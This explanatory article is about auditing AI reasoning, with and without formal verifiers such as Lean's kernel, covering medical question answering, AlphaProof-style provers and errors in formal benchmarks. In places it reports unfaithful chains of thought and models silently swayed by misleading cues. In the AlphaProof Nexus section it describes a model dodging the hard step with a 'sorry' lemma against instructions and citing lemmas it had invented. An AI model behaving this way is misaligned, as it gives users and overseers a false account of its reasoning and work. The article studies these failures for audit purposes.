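# Auditing AI reasoning with and without a formal verifier

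## What does it mean to audit reasoning, and what does a formal verifier check?

Auditing an AI system's reasoning means checking, from the outside, whether an answer deserves belief and whether the reasons offered for it hold up. In mathematics and parts of programming, a formal verifier can do much of this work. It is a computer program that checks a proof written in a formal language step by step and accepts or rejects it. Doctors, lawyers and forecasters have no such tool, but people ask the same AI systems questions from those fields too. In either setting, how much an audit can achieve depends on what the auditor wants to check.

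### Language models and their written reasoning

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers its developers adjust by training it on text. Given a passage, the network computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one, appends it to the passage and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer ends. Nothing in this procedure ties the output to evidence. As *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* points out, a model can therefore produce false statements that look evidence-based.

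In 2022 researchers found that models solved simple logic and maths problems more often when the prompt contained worked examples, or just a request to think step by step. Developers then began training models to write out intermediate steps without being prompted to, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. These models are called reasoning models, and the text they write before the answer is called the chain of thought. The model uses this text as further input when it writes the answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw text private, so outsiders often have only the answer and whatever explanation comes with it.

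Researchers have found many cases where a chain of thought is not a record of how the model got to its answer, even though it reads like one.

### What a proof assistant and its kernel do

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, one exact enough for a program to process without guessing at anyone's meaning. Lean is the proof assistant behind Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and many similar systems. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

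```lean
theorem swap_sides {α : Type} {a b : α} (h : a = b) : b = a :=
  Eq.symm h
```

The first line is the statement that, for any two things `a` and `b` of the same kind, if `a = b`, then `b = a`. The label `h` refers to the assumption `a = b`, and the conclusion `b = a` comes after the last colon. The second line is the proof.

The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks whether the second line proves the first. In Lean's logic, every statement is a type, in roughly the sense that "whole number" is a type in a programming language, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel therefore works out the type of the proof and compares it with the statement. The manual of Rocq, another proof assistant, also describes its kernel as a type checker. Here, `h` has the type `a = b`, and `Eq.symm` is a library theorem that turns a proof of any equation into a proof of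 the same equation with its sides swapped. `Eq.symm h` therefore has the type `b = a`, which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the proof were only `h`, the types would not match and Lean would reject it.

This proof relies on `Eq.symm`, which has its own proof that the kernel has also checked. That proof uses the fact that everything equals itself, along with substitution, which Lean's *Quantifiers and Equality* explains as follows: if `a = b`, then any property of `a` is also a property of `b`. Since `a` has the property "is equal to `a`", `b` must have it too, so `b = a`. Every theorem in the library can be traced back in this way to definitions and axioms, and a user can use Lean to list the axioms behind any theorem. Normally there are at most three, all standard.

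Kernels are deliberately small. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) puts the kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, at about 400 lines of code, and *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's at roughly 5,000. The rest of a proof assistant, including the automation that searches for proofs, can be complicated and buggy because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. Logicians call this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion. To believe a theorem, a reader needs to trust only the kernel, regardless of how the proof was found. According to the online guide *What is the kernel?*, Lean's kernel is small enough that outside developers can write their own version and use it to re-check exported proofs.

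For the same reason, the kernel's result does not depend on whether a professor, a neural network or a random search wrote `Eq.symm h`. The kernel also does not check whether `a` really equals `b`, which the theorem only assumes, or whether this was the theorem anyone wanted. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a hardware-design project in which no human reviewed any of the proofs. Reviewers only had to determine whether the proof passed the checker and whether the statement was the intended one.

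### Conclusion, argument and process

An audit of reasoning can examine the conclusion, the written argument for it, or the process, meaning the computation that produced it. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, draws a similar line between a "reasoning outcome" and the "reasoning behaviour" that leads to it, and observes that most work on such models attends only to the outcome. The written argument needs its own category because it can be flawed even when the conclusion is correct, and it can misdescribe the process.

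In one medical case, a model chose the right answer but gave a false reason for rejecting an alternative. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested MedGemma-27B, an open medical model, on a question from the MIR, the exam that decides which Spanish doctors get which specialty training. The question asks for the most plausible cause of newly developed digital clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, in an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease. Asked for a one-sentence reason for each option, the model picked lung carcinoma, the official answer. It dismissed pulmonary fibrosis because fibrosis "is not usually associated with digital clubbing", though fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing. The physician's commentary gives a better reason for preferring carcinoma, which is that the other conditions do not cause clubbing so suddenly.

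The example up to this point is real, but what follows is invented. Suppose the prompt had also contained the sentence "A colleague who saw the patient thinks it is lung carcinoma". Suppose also that the model usually picks another option without this sentence, and that its reply never mentions the colleague.

An auditor of the conclusion compares the answer with the key, or with the scan and biopsy results if the patient is real, and passes it. An auditor of the argument needs some medical knowledge to check each reason, and will fail the argument because it no longer rules out fibrosis once the false claim is removed. Neither audit shows whether the colleague's suggestion influenced the answer. To audit the process, someone has to delete the colleague's sentence, ask the question again a few dozen times because outputs vary from run to run, and count how often the model still chooses carcinoma.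 They then repeat the test with the colleague suggesting a different disease. If the answer changes to match the colleague's suggestion, the patient's fingers had little influence on it.

Both parts of this example have been measured. In the MIR study, models rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason in 13% to 38% of their correct answers, depending on the model. The models' confidence did not indicate which answers these were. The figures are rough because the study covered four small models, with at most 79 correct answers from each, and used another language model as the grader.

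The evidence on cues is stronger. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, in the plainest version something like "The correct answer is D." When the sentence pointed to the right option, all three models tested scored above 88%, against 47%, 66% and 78% without it. When it pointed to a wrong option, the models' visible replies did not mention it in 73% to 93% of cases. The study did not measure this omission for true cues, so the colleague's silent influence remains a supposition here. The effect also depended heavily on who gave the cue. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models, moved towards the suggested wrong answer by 71 percentage points when the cue cited an authority, but by only 4 when it cited the patient. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm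 CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also tests models with cues phrased as a colleague's opinion.

Researchers disagree about whether the process matters if the answer is right. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than about why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replied, in effect, that people need the right answer for the right reason to trust the system. The cue experiment supports Mitchell's view, at least outside mathematics. GPT-5.4 looks excellent when the added sentence is true, but when it is false, accuracy falls to 44%, well below the 78% it achieves without the sentence. A test that included only cases where the colleague was right would not reveal this.

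A model can also reach a wrong answer through reasoning that experts judge partly correct, as *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows.

### Why most fields have no formal verifier

The kernel could settle the theorem about `a` and `b` because someone had written the question as a formal statement, everyone involved accepted the same rules for getting from one step to the next, and no one disputed the premises.

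Mathematics meets all three, though the first can take a lot of work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a result of Peter Scholze's. A team of expert mathematicians needed a month to write the key intermediate theorem in Lean, before proving anything.

Some parts of programming meet these conditions. A developer can state formally that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, or that it always finishes, and then prove that this holds for every possible input, whereas testing covers only a sample. Languages such as Dafny and Verus are built for this. But nobody can formally state that an app is pleasant to use. Even in a well-suited project, the kernel may not check every step. *AI with Authority* used a kernel to check the step from specification to hardware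 design. For later steps it used a different kind of automated equivalence check, because as of August 2026 nobody had published a general translator into Lean from Verilog, a chip design language.

In the clubbing question, "most plausible cause" would need a formal definition, presumably in terms of probabilities that nobody has for this patient. Lean's rules of inference are also a poor fit, because a medical conclusion that is reasonable today can be overturned by tomorrow's blood test, whereas a theorem proved in Lean stays proved whatever one learns later. The premises are the biggest problem. If someone formalised the model's argument that fibrosis does not cause clubbing, this patient's disease caused clubbing, and therefore this patient's disease is not fibrosis, the kernel would accept it because the inference is valid. The first premise is false, but the kernel does not check whether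 premises are medically true.

The patent-analysis system mentioned above has this problem. It uses Lean to certify conclusions about patents, but some of its inputs are match scores from a machine-learning model. Its designers class those scores, and any computation that depends on them, as untrusted. A certificate can show that a conclusion follows from the scores, but not that the scores are right.

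Some questions combine steps that a program can check with steps that need judgement. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) deals with medical calculations, where a model has to choose a formula, find the patient's values in a clinical note and then do the arithmetic. The older benchmark scored only the final number, with a generous tolerance, and one model got the right number despite inventing several facts. A program could verify the arithmetic, but choosing the formula and reading the note take judgement.

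Judging reasoning takes experts a long time, and doctors sometimes disagree. Expert grading of models' reasoning on the 500 questions that Zhou and colleagues collected took about 62 hours on average. In the MIR study, the commenting physician disagreed with the official answer on 15 of 123 questions, although faults in one year's answer key may explain some of those disagreements.

### Soundness and completeness

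Logicians judge a verifier by two properties. It is sound if it accepts nothing false, and complete if it rejects nothing true. Either is trivial to get alone, since a program can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Having both is harder, and for mathematics as a whole it is impossible. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with checkable axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. So when the kernel rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true. That proof may be wrong, or the system may have no proof of it.

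An auditor most needs soundness, meaning that it never accepts an invalid argument. When it rejects a valid argument, someone has to try again, but an invalid argument that it accepts circulates as certified. Rute (2025), listing what a good proof-checking tool should do in the Lean community's chat archive, would tolerate a few false negatives "but no false positives".

A checker must be more reliable when a machine writes the proofs, because machines make so many attempts. Tan notes that the Goedel-Prover system generated up to 25,600 candidate proofs for its hardest problems. Wrongly accepting one bad proof in a thousand would be a fine record for a human referee, but a checker with that error rate would accept about 25 of those candidates if they were all bad. Lean's reference manual accordingly classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones and recommends stricter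 checks for them.

Soundness depends on the kernel's code as well as its logic. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a contradiction. An independently written checker did not have this bug, although it had recently had a different one.

Fields without a formal verifier need another checker, often a second language model, and both kinds of error are routine with such checkers. The AI judge in the MIR study marked one reason as wrong for three of the four models even though it matched the physician's own. This was a failure of completeness, which the researchers found because they looked at that case. No physician has rated the judge's grading, so nobody knows how many bad reasons it accepted.

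## What does pairing a learned generator with a formal verifier make auditable?

A formal verifier checks a proof the same way regardless of who or what wrote it, so developers can pair one with a neural network that is wrong most of the time. The network proposes proofs, the verifier rejects the invalid ones, and the user sees only those that pass. An auditor can then be very confident in a theorem and its formal proof while knowing almost nothing about the network.

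### How AlphaProof learns from the kernel

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns to write Lean proofs by trial and error.

Learning by trial and error takes many problems, and people have written relatively few in Lean, so Google DeepMind trained a Gemini language model to translate ordinary maths problems into Lean statements (autoformalisation). Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) mentions about a million source problems, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) puts the number of formal statements at 80 million. Some of these translations are bound to be wrong, but that does little harm in training, because a proof of a mistranslated problem can still be valid. A bad translation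 can also turn a true theorem into a false statement, but AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and does so half the time in the training settings that Hubert and colleagues published.

AlphaProof writes a proof as a series of tactics, which are short commands that change what remains to be proved. In the theorem `swap_sides` from the previous section, the initial goal is `b = a`. The tactic `symm` turns this goal into `a = b`, and `exact h` then finishes the proof, because `h` is the assumption that `a = b`. Harder problems have too many possible tactics to try them all, so AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network proposes six at a time and estimates how promising the resulting positions are. Lean runs each tactic and returns either an error or a list of the remaining goals. If a tactic splits a goal in two, both new goals must be proved. A search algorithm taken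 from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, picks which position to explore next.

When no goals remain, the kernel checks the finished proof, and the result is the reward. If the kernel accepts the proof, the training program adjusts the network to make the proof's tactics more likely in similar positions. If the search fails, the next attempt at the same statement gets 17% more search steps. The limit starts at 250 steps and stops growing at 16,000, which it reaches after about 27 failures. No person grades these proofs, and the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone could follow them.

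For the hardest problems, AlphaProof runs this training loop again on a single problem. It generates up to millions of variants and trains on the ones it proves until it can prove the original. On number theory problems from past Olympiads, Hubert and colleagues report a solve rate of 39% with two minutes of computing per problem on one of Google's TPU chips, and 76% with 500 TPU-days and training on variants. In combinatorics, the same extra computing and training raised the rate only from 11% to 20%.

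### From the 2024 Olympiad to open problems

Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, together with a geometry system called AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The systems worked under easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

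Newer systems have done better. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the Lean-based system Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO. Two others, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a difficult contest for undergraduates.

Developers have since turned to unsolved problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) presents AlphaProof Nexus, which starts from a Lean file containing a theorem whose proof is replaced by `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean temporarily accepts. A general-purpose language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file, Lean returns error messages, and the model revises. The model can write a helper lemma with its own `sorry` and return to it later, or pass the lemma to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof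 or a failure message. A run succeeds only when no `sorry` remains. The most elaborate version also uses a cheaper model to rank unfinished attempts, because a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

This version solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). When the researchers reran the nine Erdős problems with a basic version, without AlphaProof or the ranking, it solved all nine but cost more on the harder ones. They didn't try it on the other 344, so nobody knows whether it would have solved as many if it had started with all 353.

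Later results also favour simple loops around strong general models. In *OEIS Open* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the same 492 conjectures, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, against 9% for AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost. The counts may not be strictly comparable, because Tsoukalas and colleagues included only proofs that survived a manual review of whether the statement was right and the result new. The verifier can also be a bottleneck. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compares a newer prover, h1, with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problems. On one of them, every h1 attempt ran into Lean's time limits.

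AI systems can also reach such results without formal proof. Aarhus University, where one of the AlphaProof Nexus researchers works, distinguishes formal systems from informal ones, which write their arguments in prose for experts to check. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that OpenAI used a model without a Lean compiler to disprove an Erdős conjecture about unit distances.

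On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Claude. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that it contains about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the proof assistant and its main library, announced that they had checked the proof and had "full confidence" in it, according to *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026).

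### Proofs that people can read, and proofs they can't

A proof that the kernel accepts can be nearly unreadable. Hubert and colleagues print several of AlphaProof's proofs, including one that calculates an integral and partway through splits into two cases, according to whether any real numbers exist. The kernel accepts the split because it is logically valid, though a mathematician would not bother with it. Other proofs use `and` as a variable name. This is about what one would expect, since AlphaProof's reward ignores readability.

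People can sometimes fix this afterwards. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a prose account of a Lean proof by Aristotle. The problem was the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. Before anyone wrote the account, the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again on its own proof to get a simpler version.

AlphaGeometry avoids much of the problem by limiting what the network does. Many geometry proofs depend on drawing one extra point or line, after which the rest follows by standard rules. A language model proposes the extra point, and a symbolic engine, a conventional program with fixed rules of geometry, derives the consequences.

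Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO was to prove that two angles in a figure add up to 180 degrees. AlphaGeometry 2 proposed a new point E on a line through B, chosen so that angle AEB is a right angle. The figure already contained L, the midpoint of AB. In a right-angled triangle, the midpoint of the longest side is equally far from all three corners, so L is the same distance from A, B and E. That gives the engine several pairs of similar triangles, and the result follows from them. The system took 19 seconds to solve the problem once it had the formal version.

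A person can check this argument by hand and see what E is for, but how the model came up with E is as obscure as anything in AlphaProof. The method that makes the argument readable also works only where a fixed set of rules can do nearly all the deduction. *LeanMarathon* (2026) doesn't count AlphaGeometry's outputs as machine-checked proofs as Lean proofs are, so confidence in them depends on the engine's rules and on whoever reads the result.

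### Why nobody has to trust the network

In *ProofEvolve*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee behind these systems as a theorem about their own system. Its language model can propose to break a goal into smaller goals, repair a step that Lean has rejected, or apply a previously proved result from the system's library. Lean checks each proposal. The system adds accepted proposals to a trusted store of partial proofs and records rejected ones in a separate error log. Any newly proved result can join the library.

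The theorem covers runs of any length, whatever the model proposes. The kernel has checked every step in the stored partial proofs, every goal marked as finished has a complete proof that the kernel accepts, and every result in the library has a checked proof. A rejected proposal leaves the partial proofs and the library unchanged. Any proof ProofEvolve returns will therefore pass the kernel's check.

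The proof of this theorem is a simple induction. By assumption, the stores contain only checked material at the start. A failed proposal leaves them unchanged, and a successful one adds only a step that the kernel has checked. The argument doesn't depend on the model's training, accuracy or intentions. The theorem would still hold if a program that types random characters replaced the model, although the system would almost never prove anything.

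A bad network makes the system less complete but doesn't affect its soundness. When Ye and colleagues sampled Claude Opus 4.8 sixteen times per problem without search, it solved none of the problems in their Putnam benchmark. The same model inside ProofEvolve solved 71%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, set to low reasoning effort, got hardly any steps accepted. The soundness guarantee was the same in every ProofEvolve run. The researchers also re-checked accepted proofs more than 400 times and found no false positives, which is a useful test of whether their software follows the algorithm in the theorem.

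The theorem shows only that returned proofs pass the kernel, and it doesn't rule out bugs in the kernel. It assumes that the kernel is fixed and that only checked operations can write to the trusted stores. The network must also be unable to change the problem it is given. In AlphaProof Nexus, the model edits the file that contains the problem statement, so the user marks which parts it may change, and a separate validator checks that the statement hasn't changed in an unsafe way.

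Within those limits, a misleading hint like those that swayed the medical models does much less damage. It can push a Lean-based system towards a false conjecture, but the kernel will reject every attempted proof, so the auditor doesn't need to find out whether the hint had any influence.

### Can an opaque program give mathematical knowledge?

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, ask whether a person can have a priori knowledge of a theorem purely because a computer reports that it is true. Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its justification rests on reasoning alone, as with an ordinary proof, and empirical if it rests partly on observation.

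The question goes back to the four colour theorem. Four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1977 by reducing it to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to check. No person could check the result by hand. Two years later, Thomas Tymoczko argued that knowledge of the theorem was therefore empirical, because it depended on carefully written programs being reliable, which people can only learn from experience.

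Tyler Burge disagreed, and compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma in the morning is entitled to use it in the afternoon without first testing her memory, as long as she has no reason to think it is failing. Her proof relies on the lemma and includes no claim about her brain. Burge held that Appel and Haken's program deserved the same default trust, because it carried out their own reasoning, only faster.

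Duede and Davey accept this for programs that are "mathematically transparent", meaning that the users understand the procedure and could in principle say what the program is doing at any moment. A trained network isn't transparent in this sense, because nobody can state the rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. If a network with a perfect record classified all 1,834 cases as four-colourable, people would have strong inductive evidence for the theorem, much as they would if a mathematical genius with a long record of being right vouched for it but couldn't explain why. Duede and Davey don't think such evidence amounts to mathematical knowledge.

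Their solution is to have the network store a complete formal proof and to run a transparent checker on it. If the checker finds no error, people know a priori that a correct proof exists and therefore that the theorem is true. This knowledge comes from the checker, so it doesn't matter that the network is opaque or that the proof is too long for anyone to read.

The Riemann proof is nearly the case they imagined. Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and nobody can read the proof's 17 million lines. How well the argument works here depends on several assumptions.

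An obvious objection to the comparison with memory is that the mathematician once understood the lemma she remembers, whereas nobody has ever understood the whole Riemann proof. Duede and Davey can fairly answer that Appel and Haken understood their procedure but never looked at most of their cases either. The default trust is harder to defend, because it lasts only as long as people have no reason for doubt, and the kernel bug of July 2026 had given Lean's users one. In response, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files and got the same exported proof, according to the joint statement that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprints in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), and several independent checkers then accepted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using several helps because a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.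 Tymoczko would have recognised this as reasoning about the reliability of equipment. But mathematicians also ask colleagues to re-read long proofs, and few of them conclude that mathematics is an experimental science. Whether the knowledge is a priori remains disputed, but an auditor can rely on the check either way.

The claim that a network's output provides only inductive grounds for belief seems to hold for now, but it would fail for a particular network if researchers worked out the algorithm it runs. The claim also shows why the stored proof matters so much. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, has a sound mathematical basis. As Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports, the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists decided what to do with it. Until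 the proof is released, outsiders can judge the result only by OpenAI's record and reputation.

Real checkers are also less transparent than the one in the argument. Duede and Davey picture a program that works as a person would, so that a user could say it was on inference 15,435 and was confirming that a familiar rule had been used correctly. Lean's kernel compares types instead, but it is small enough for a determined reader to learn what it does at each point, which probably satisfies the "in principle" requirement. But most mathematicians who use Lean have never read the kernel and trust it because experts do. Such testimony is a good reason to believe a theorem, but it isn't the understanding Burge's argument requires. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound.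 Those proofs make the checkers more trustworthy but no easier for the average user to understand.

A correct proof shows that the theorem is true only if the axioms are true and the formal statement means what people think it means. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had checked it carefully, but formal statements of less famous problems are sometimes wrong.

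### What an accepted proof leaves out about the network

Even if Duede and Davey are right on every point, the knowledge they describe is about the theorem. An auditor can learn very little from an accepted proof about the network or why it chose the steps it did. Tsoukalas and colleagues print an example run on Erdős problem 125, in which the model had to fill in whether the answer was True or False before proving it. The prompt contained an earlier attempt with the answer False. The model wrote that it was analysing the structure of the problem and that the answer should be False. It may have worked this out, or it may have copied the earlier attempt and found a justification afterwards. The proof is equally valid either way, so checking it can't settle which happened.

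A finished proof also omits the failed attempts. In the same run, AlphaProof couldn't prove one large lemma, so the model broke it into three smaller ones that AlphaProof later proved. The final file shows only the lemmas that worked. Developers can keep a fuller record, as Ye and colleagues do by logging rejected proposals and Lean's error messages. An auditor can use such a log to see what the network tried and where Lean rejected it, but not where the proposals came from.

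The biggest gap concerns how the network would behave on a task with no checker. Tsoukalas and colleagues got some idea of this by reading the most promising unfinished attempts on a random sample of problems that AlphaProof Nexus had failed to solve. The model had often moved the whole difficulty into a single helper lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words and had `sorry` in place of a proof. It did this even when the prompt told it not to. In several other attempts, the model relied on lemmas that it described as established results from the literature but had made up. None of this produced a false theorem, because an attempt that contains `sorry` doesn't count as a proof. A user who asked the same model similar questions in ordinary prose would have no such protection against the invented lemmas.

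A list of accepted proofs doesn't show how often the model fails, because the kernel has already removed the failures. Ye and colleagues gave an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, one attempt at each of 744 competition-style theorems, and the kernel accepted about half of its proofs. Anyone who saw only the accepted half would count no errors. A hospital considering this model for diagnosis would need to know its error rate on medical questions before any filtering.

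## What can still be wrong when a formal proof is accepted?

When the kernel accepts a proof, the Lean statement follows from Lean's axioms. But people usually start from a question in a textbook or research paper, and someone has to translate it into Lean and later describe the result to others. Either step can introduce an error that the kernel won't detect.

### From the question to the reported result

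Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, break the path into five steps:

1. Someone poses a question in ordinary language. It may be ambiguous or rest on a mistake.
2. A person or an AI system translates the question into a Lean statement. The translation may drop a condition or change the meaning.
3. A person or an AI system writes a proof of the Lean statement.
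4. The kernel checks that the proof establishes the Lean statement.
5. Someone reports the outcome, perhaps as a benchmark score or a press release.

The kernel gives certainty only at step 4, and only about the Lean statement. It catches bad proofs from step 3, but the other steps have no comparable check.

Some problems are already wrong before anyone translates them into Lean. One problem in ProverBench, a set of Lean problems for testing AI provers, concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It says the solutions are given by x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, and the two sides of the equation equal 28 and 40. The problem has x and u swapped. The correct formula, u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16. A perfect translation of the printed problem would therefore be false. The actual Lean version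 also never defines u.

Reports of formal proof results can also mislead. At least five versions of miniF2F, a popular benchmark, are in use, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that papers often don't specify which one they used, so their scores may not be comparable. When OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten research results in August 2026, it gave the cost per problem but not the number of problems its model had attempted (Kallel and El Louadi, *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, 2026), so readers can't work out a success rate.

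Most of the trouble, though, comes from the translation. A formal statement has statement fidelity if it means what the original question meant.

### Three translations of one theorem

The extreme value theorem is a standard result in calculus. A common short version is "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both end points included. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, a workshop paper, compare three Lean translations, which look like this with more descriptive names:

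```lean
theorem evt_faithful {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

theorem evt_no_nonempty {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

theorem evt_swapped {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
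```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every". `evt_faithful` has the same conclusion as the extreme value theorem, that K contains a point x where f is at least as large as at every other point y of K.

The version `evt_no_nonempty` omits the condition that K contains at least one point. The statement is therefore false, because the empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it, but it contains no x at which a maximum could occur. It is also the more literal translation, since the English sentence omits the condition too, and mathematicians assume it without thinking. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, met the same problem when they formalised statistical learning theory, where textbooks routinely leave out technical assumptions that Lean requires.

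In `evt_swapped`, the two quantifiers are swapped. The conclusion is now that for every y in K, there is some x in K where f is at least as large as at y. Taking x to be y proves this without using compactness or continuity. The conclusion doesn't imply that f has a maximum. For example, f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, yet it satisfies the conclusion there.

Of the two bad translations, `evt_swapped` is more dangerous. No one can prove `evt_no_nonempty`, so a prover will fail or find a counterexample, and either outcome may lead someone to look at the statement again. But a prover will prove `evt_swapped` within seconds, and the kernel will accept that proof just as it would accept a proof of the real theorem.

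Experts make this kind of mistake too. Kallel and El Louadi recount a case from Flyspeck, the project that formally verified Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. Hales bounded the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. In 2017 a reader noticed that his constant c could depend on the packing, whereas the intended statement has one constant for all packings. The difference is again the order of two quantifiers. For each packing, c/r still shrinks to zero as r grows, so the conjectured limit of π/√18 follows and the mistake did little damage, but someone had to work that out by hand.

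Mohammad and Sheikh estimate that a leading AI translator changed the meaning of about 19% of the statements it translated into Lean. Two experts labelled the 384 translations in that test and mostly agreed with each other. The rate could be quite different for other translators and other areas of mathematics.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Widely used statements written by people also contain errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five benchmarks that researchers use to compare AI provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Counting later copies and corrected editions, they examined 13 versions with about 10,000 problems.

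Some programs search Lean statements for common mistakes. Many of these mistakes come from Lean's arithmetic, which assigns a result to every operation. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A translator who forgets this can change a problem without noticing. One program looks for subtractions of natural numbers and tries to prove that the number being subtracted is never the larger one. If it can't, it reports the statement as suspicious. Other programs search for specific numbers that make a statement false, or for hypotheses that contradict each other. A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is worthless because anything follows from a contradiction. For example, an early CombiBench problem assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain sequence, although Lean could easily prove that a smaller one was.

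The search produced 4,833 findings. The programs also certified the fault mechanically for 398 of them (399 in one passage of the paper), for example with a counterexample.

The true error rate could be higher or lower than any figure calculated from these counts. Dividing 4,833 by 10,000, for example, doesn't show that about half the problems are wrong. The 13 versions overlap, so the programs counted many faults more than once, and a single problem can trigger several warnings. Some warnings are also false alarms, because the condition reported missing is present in a form the program doesn't detect. The 398 certified faults are much more reliable, but they can include repeats too. The programs can also miss errors, because they can't check whether a sensible-looking statement matches the original question. They would probably find nothing wrong with `evt_swapped`.

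Judging fidelity by hand is also difficult, and one of the paper's own examples appears to be mistaken. A ProofNet problem from a linear algebra textbook concerns a linear map on a finite-dimensional space, and the Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the theorem needs this condition, but it needs only that the map's null space has a complement. Every subspace of a vector space has one by the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard axioms include. The Lean version is therefore true, and more general than the textbook's. Whether it counts as unfaithful depends on what the benchmark is for. A more general theorem may be harder to prove, which matters for a test of provers, but it still implies the textbook result.

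Errors in a benchmark can raise a prover's score by making a statement trivial to prove, or lower it by making a statement false and therefore impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found both effects when they corrected subsets of the problems.

### Meta's 26 textbooks

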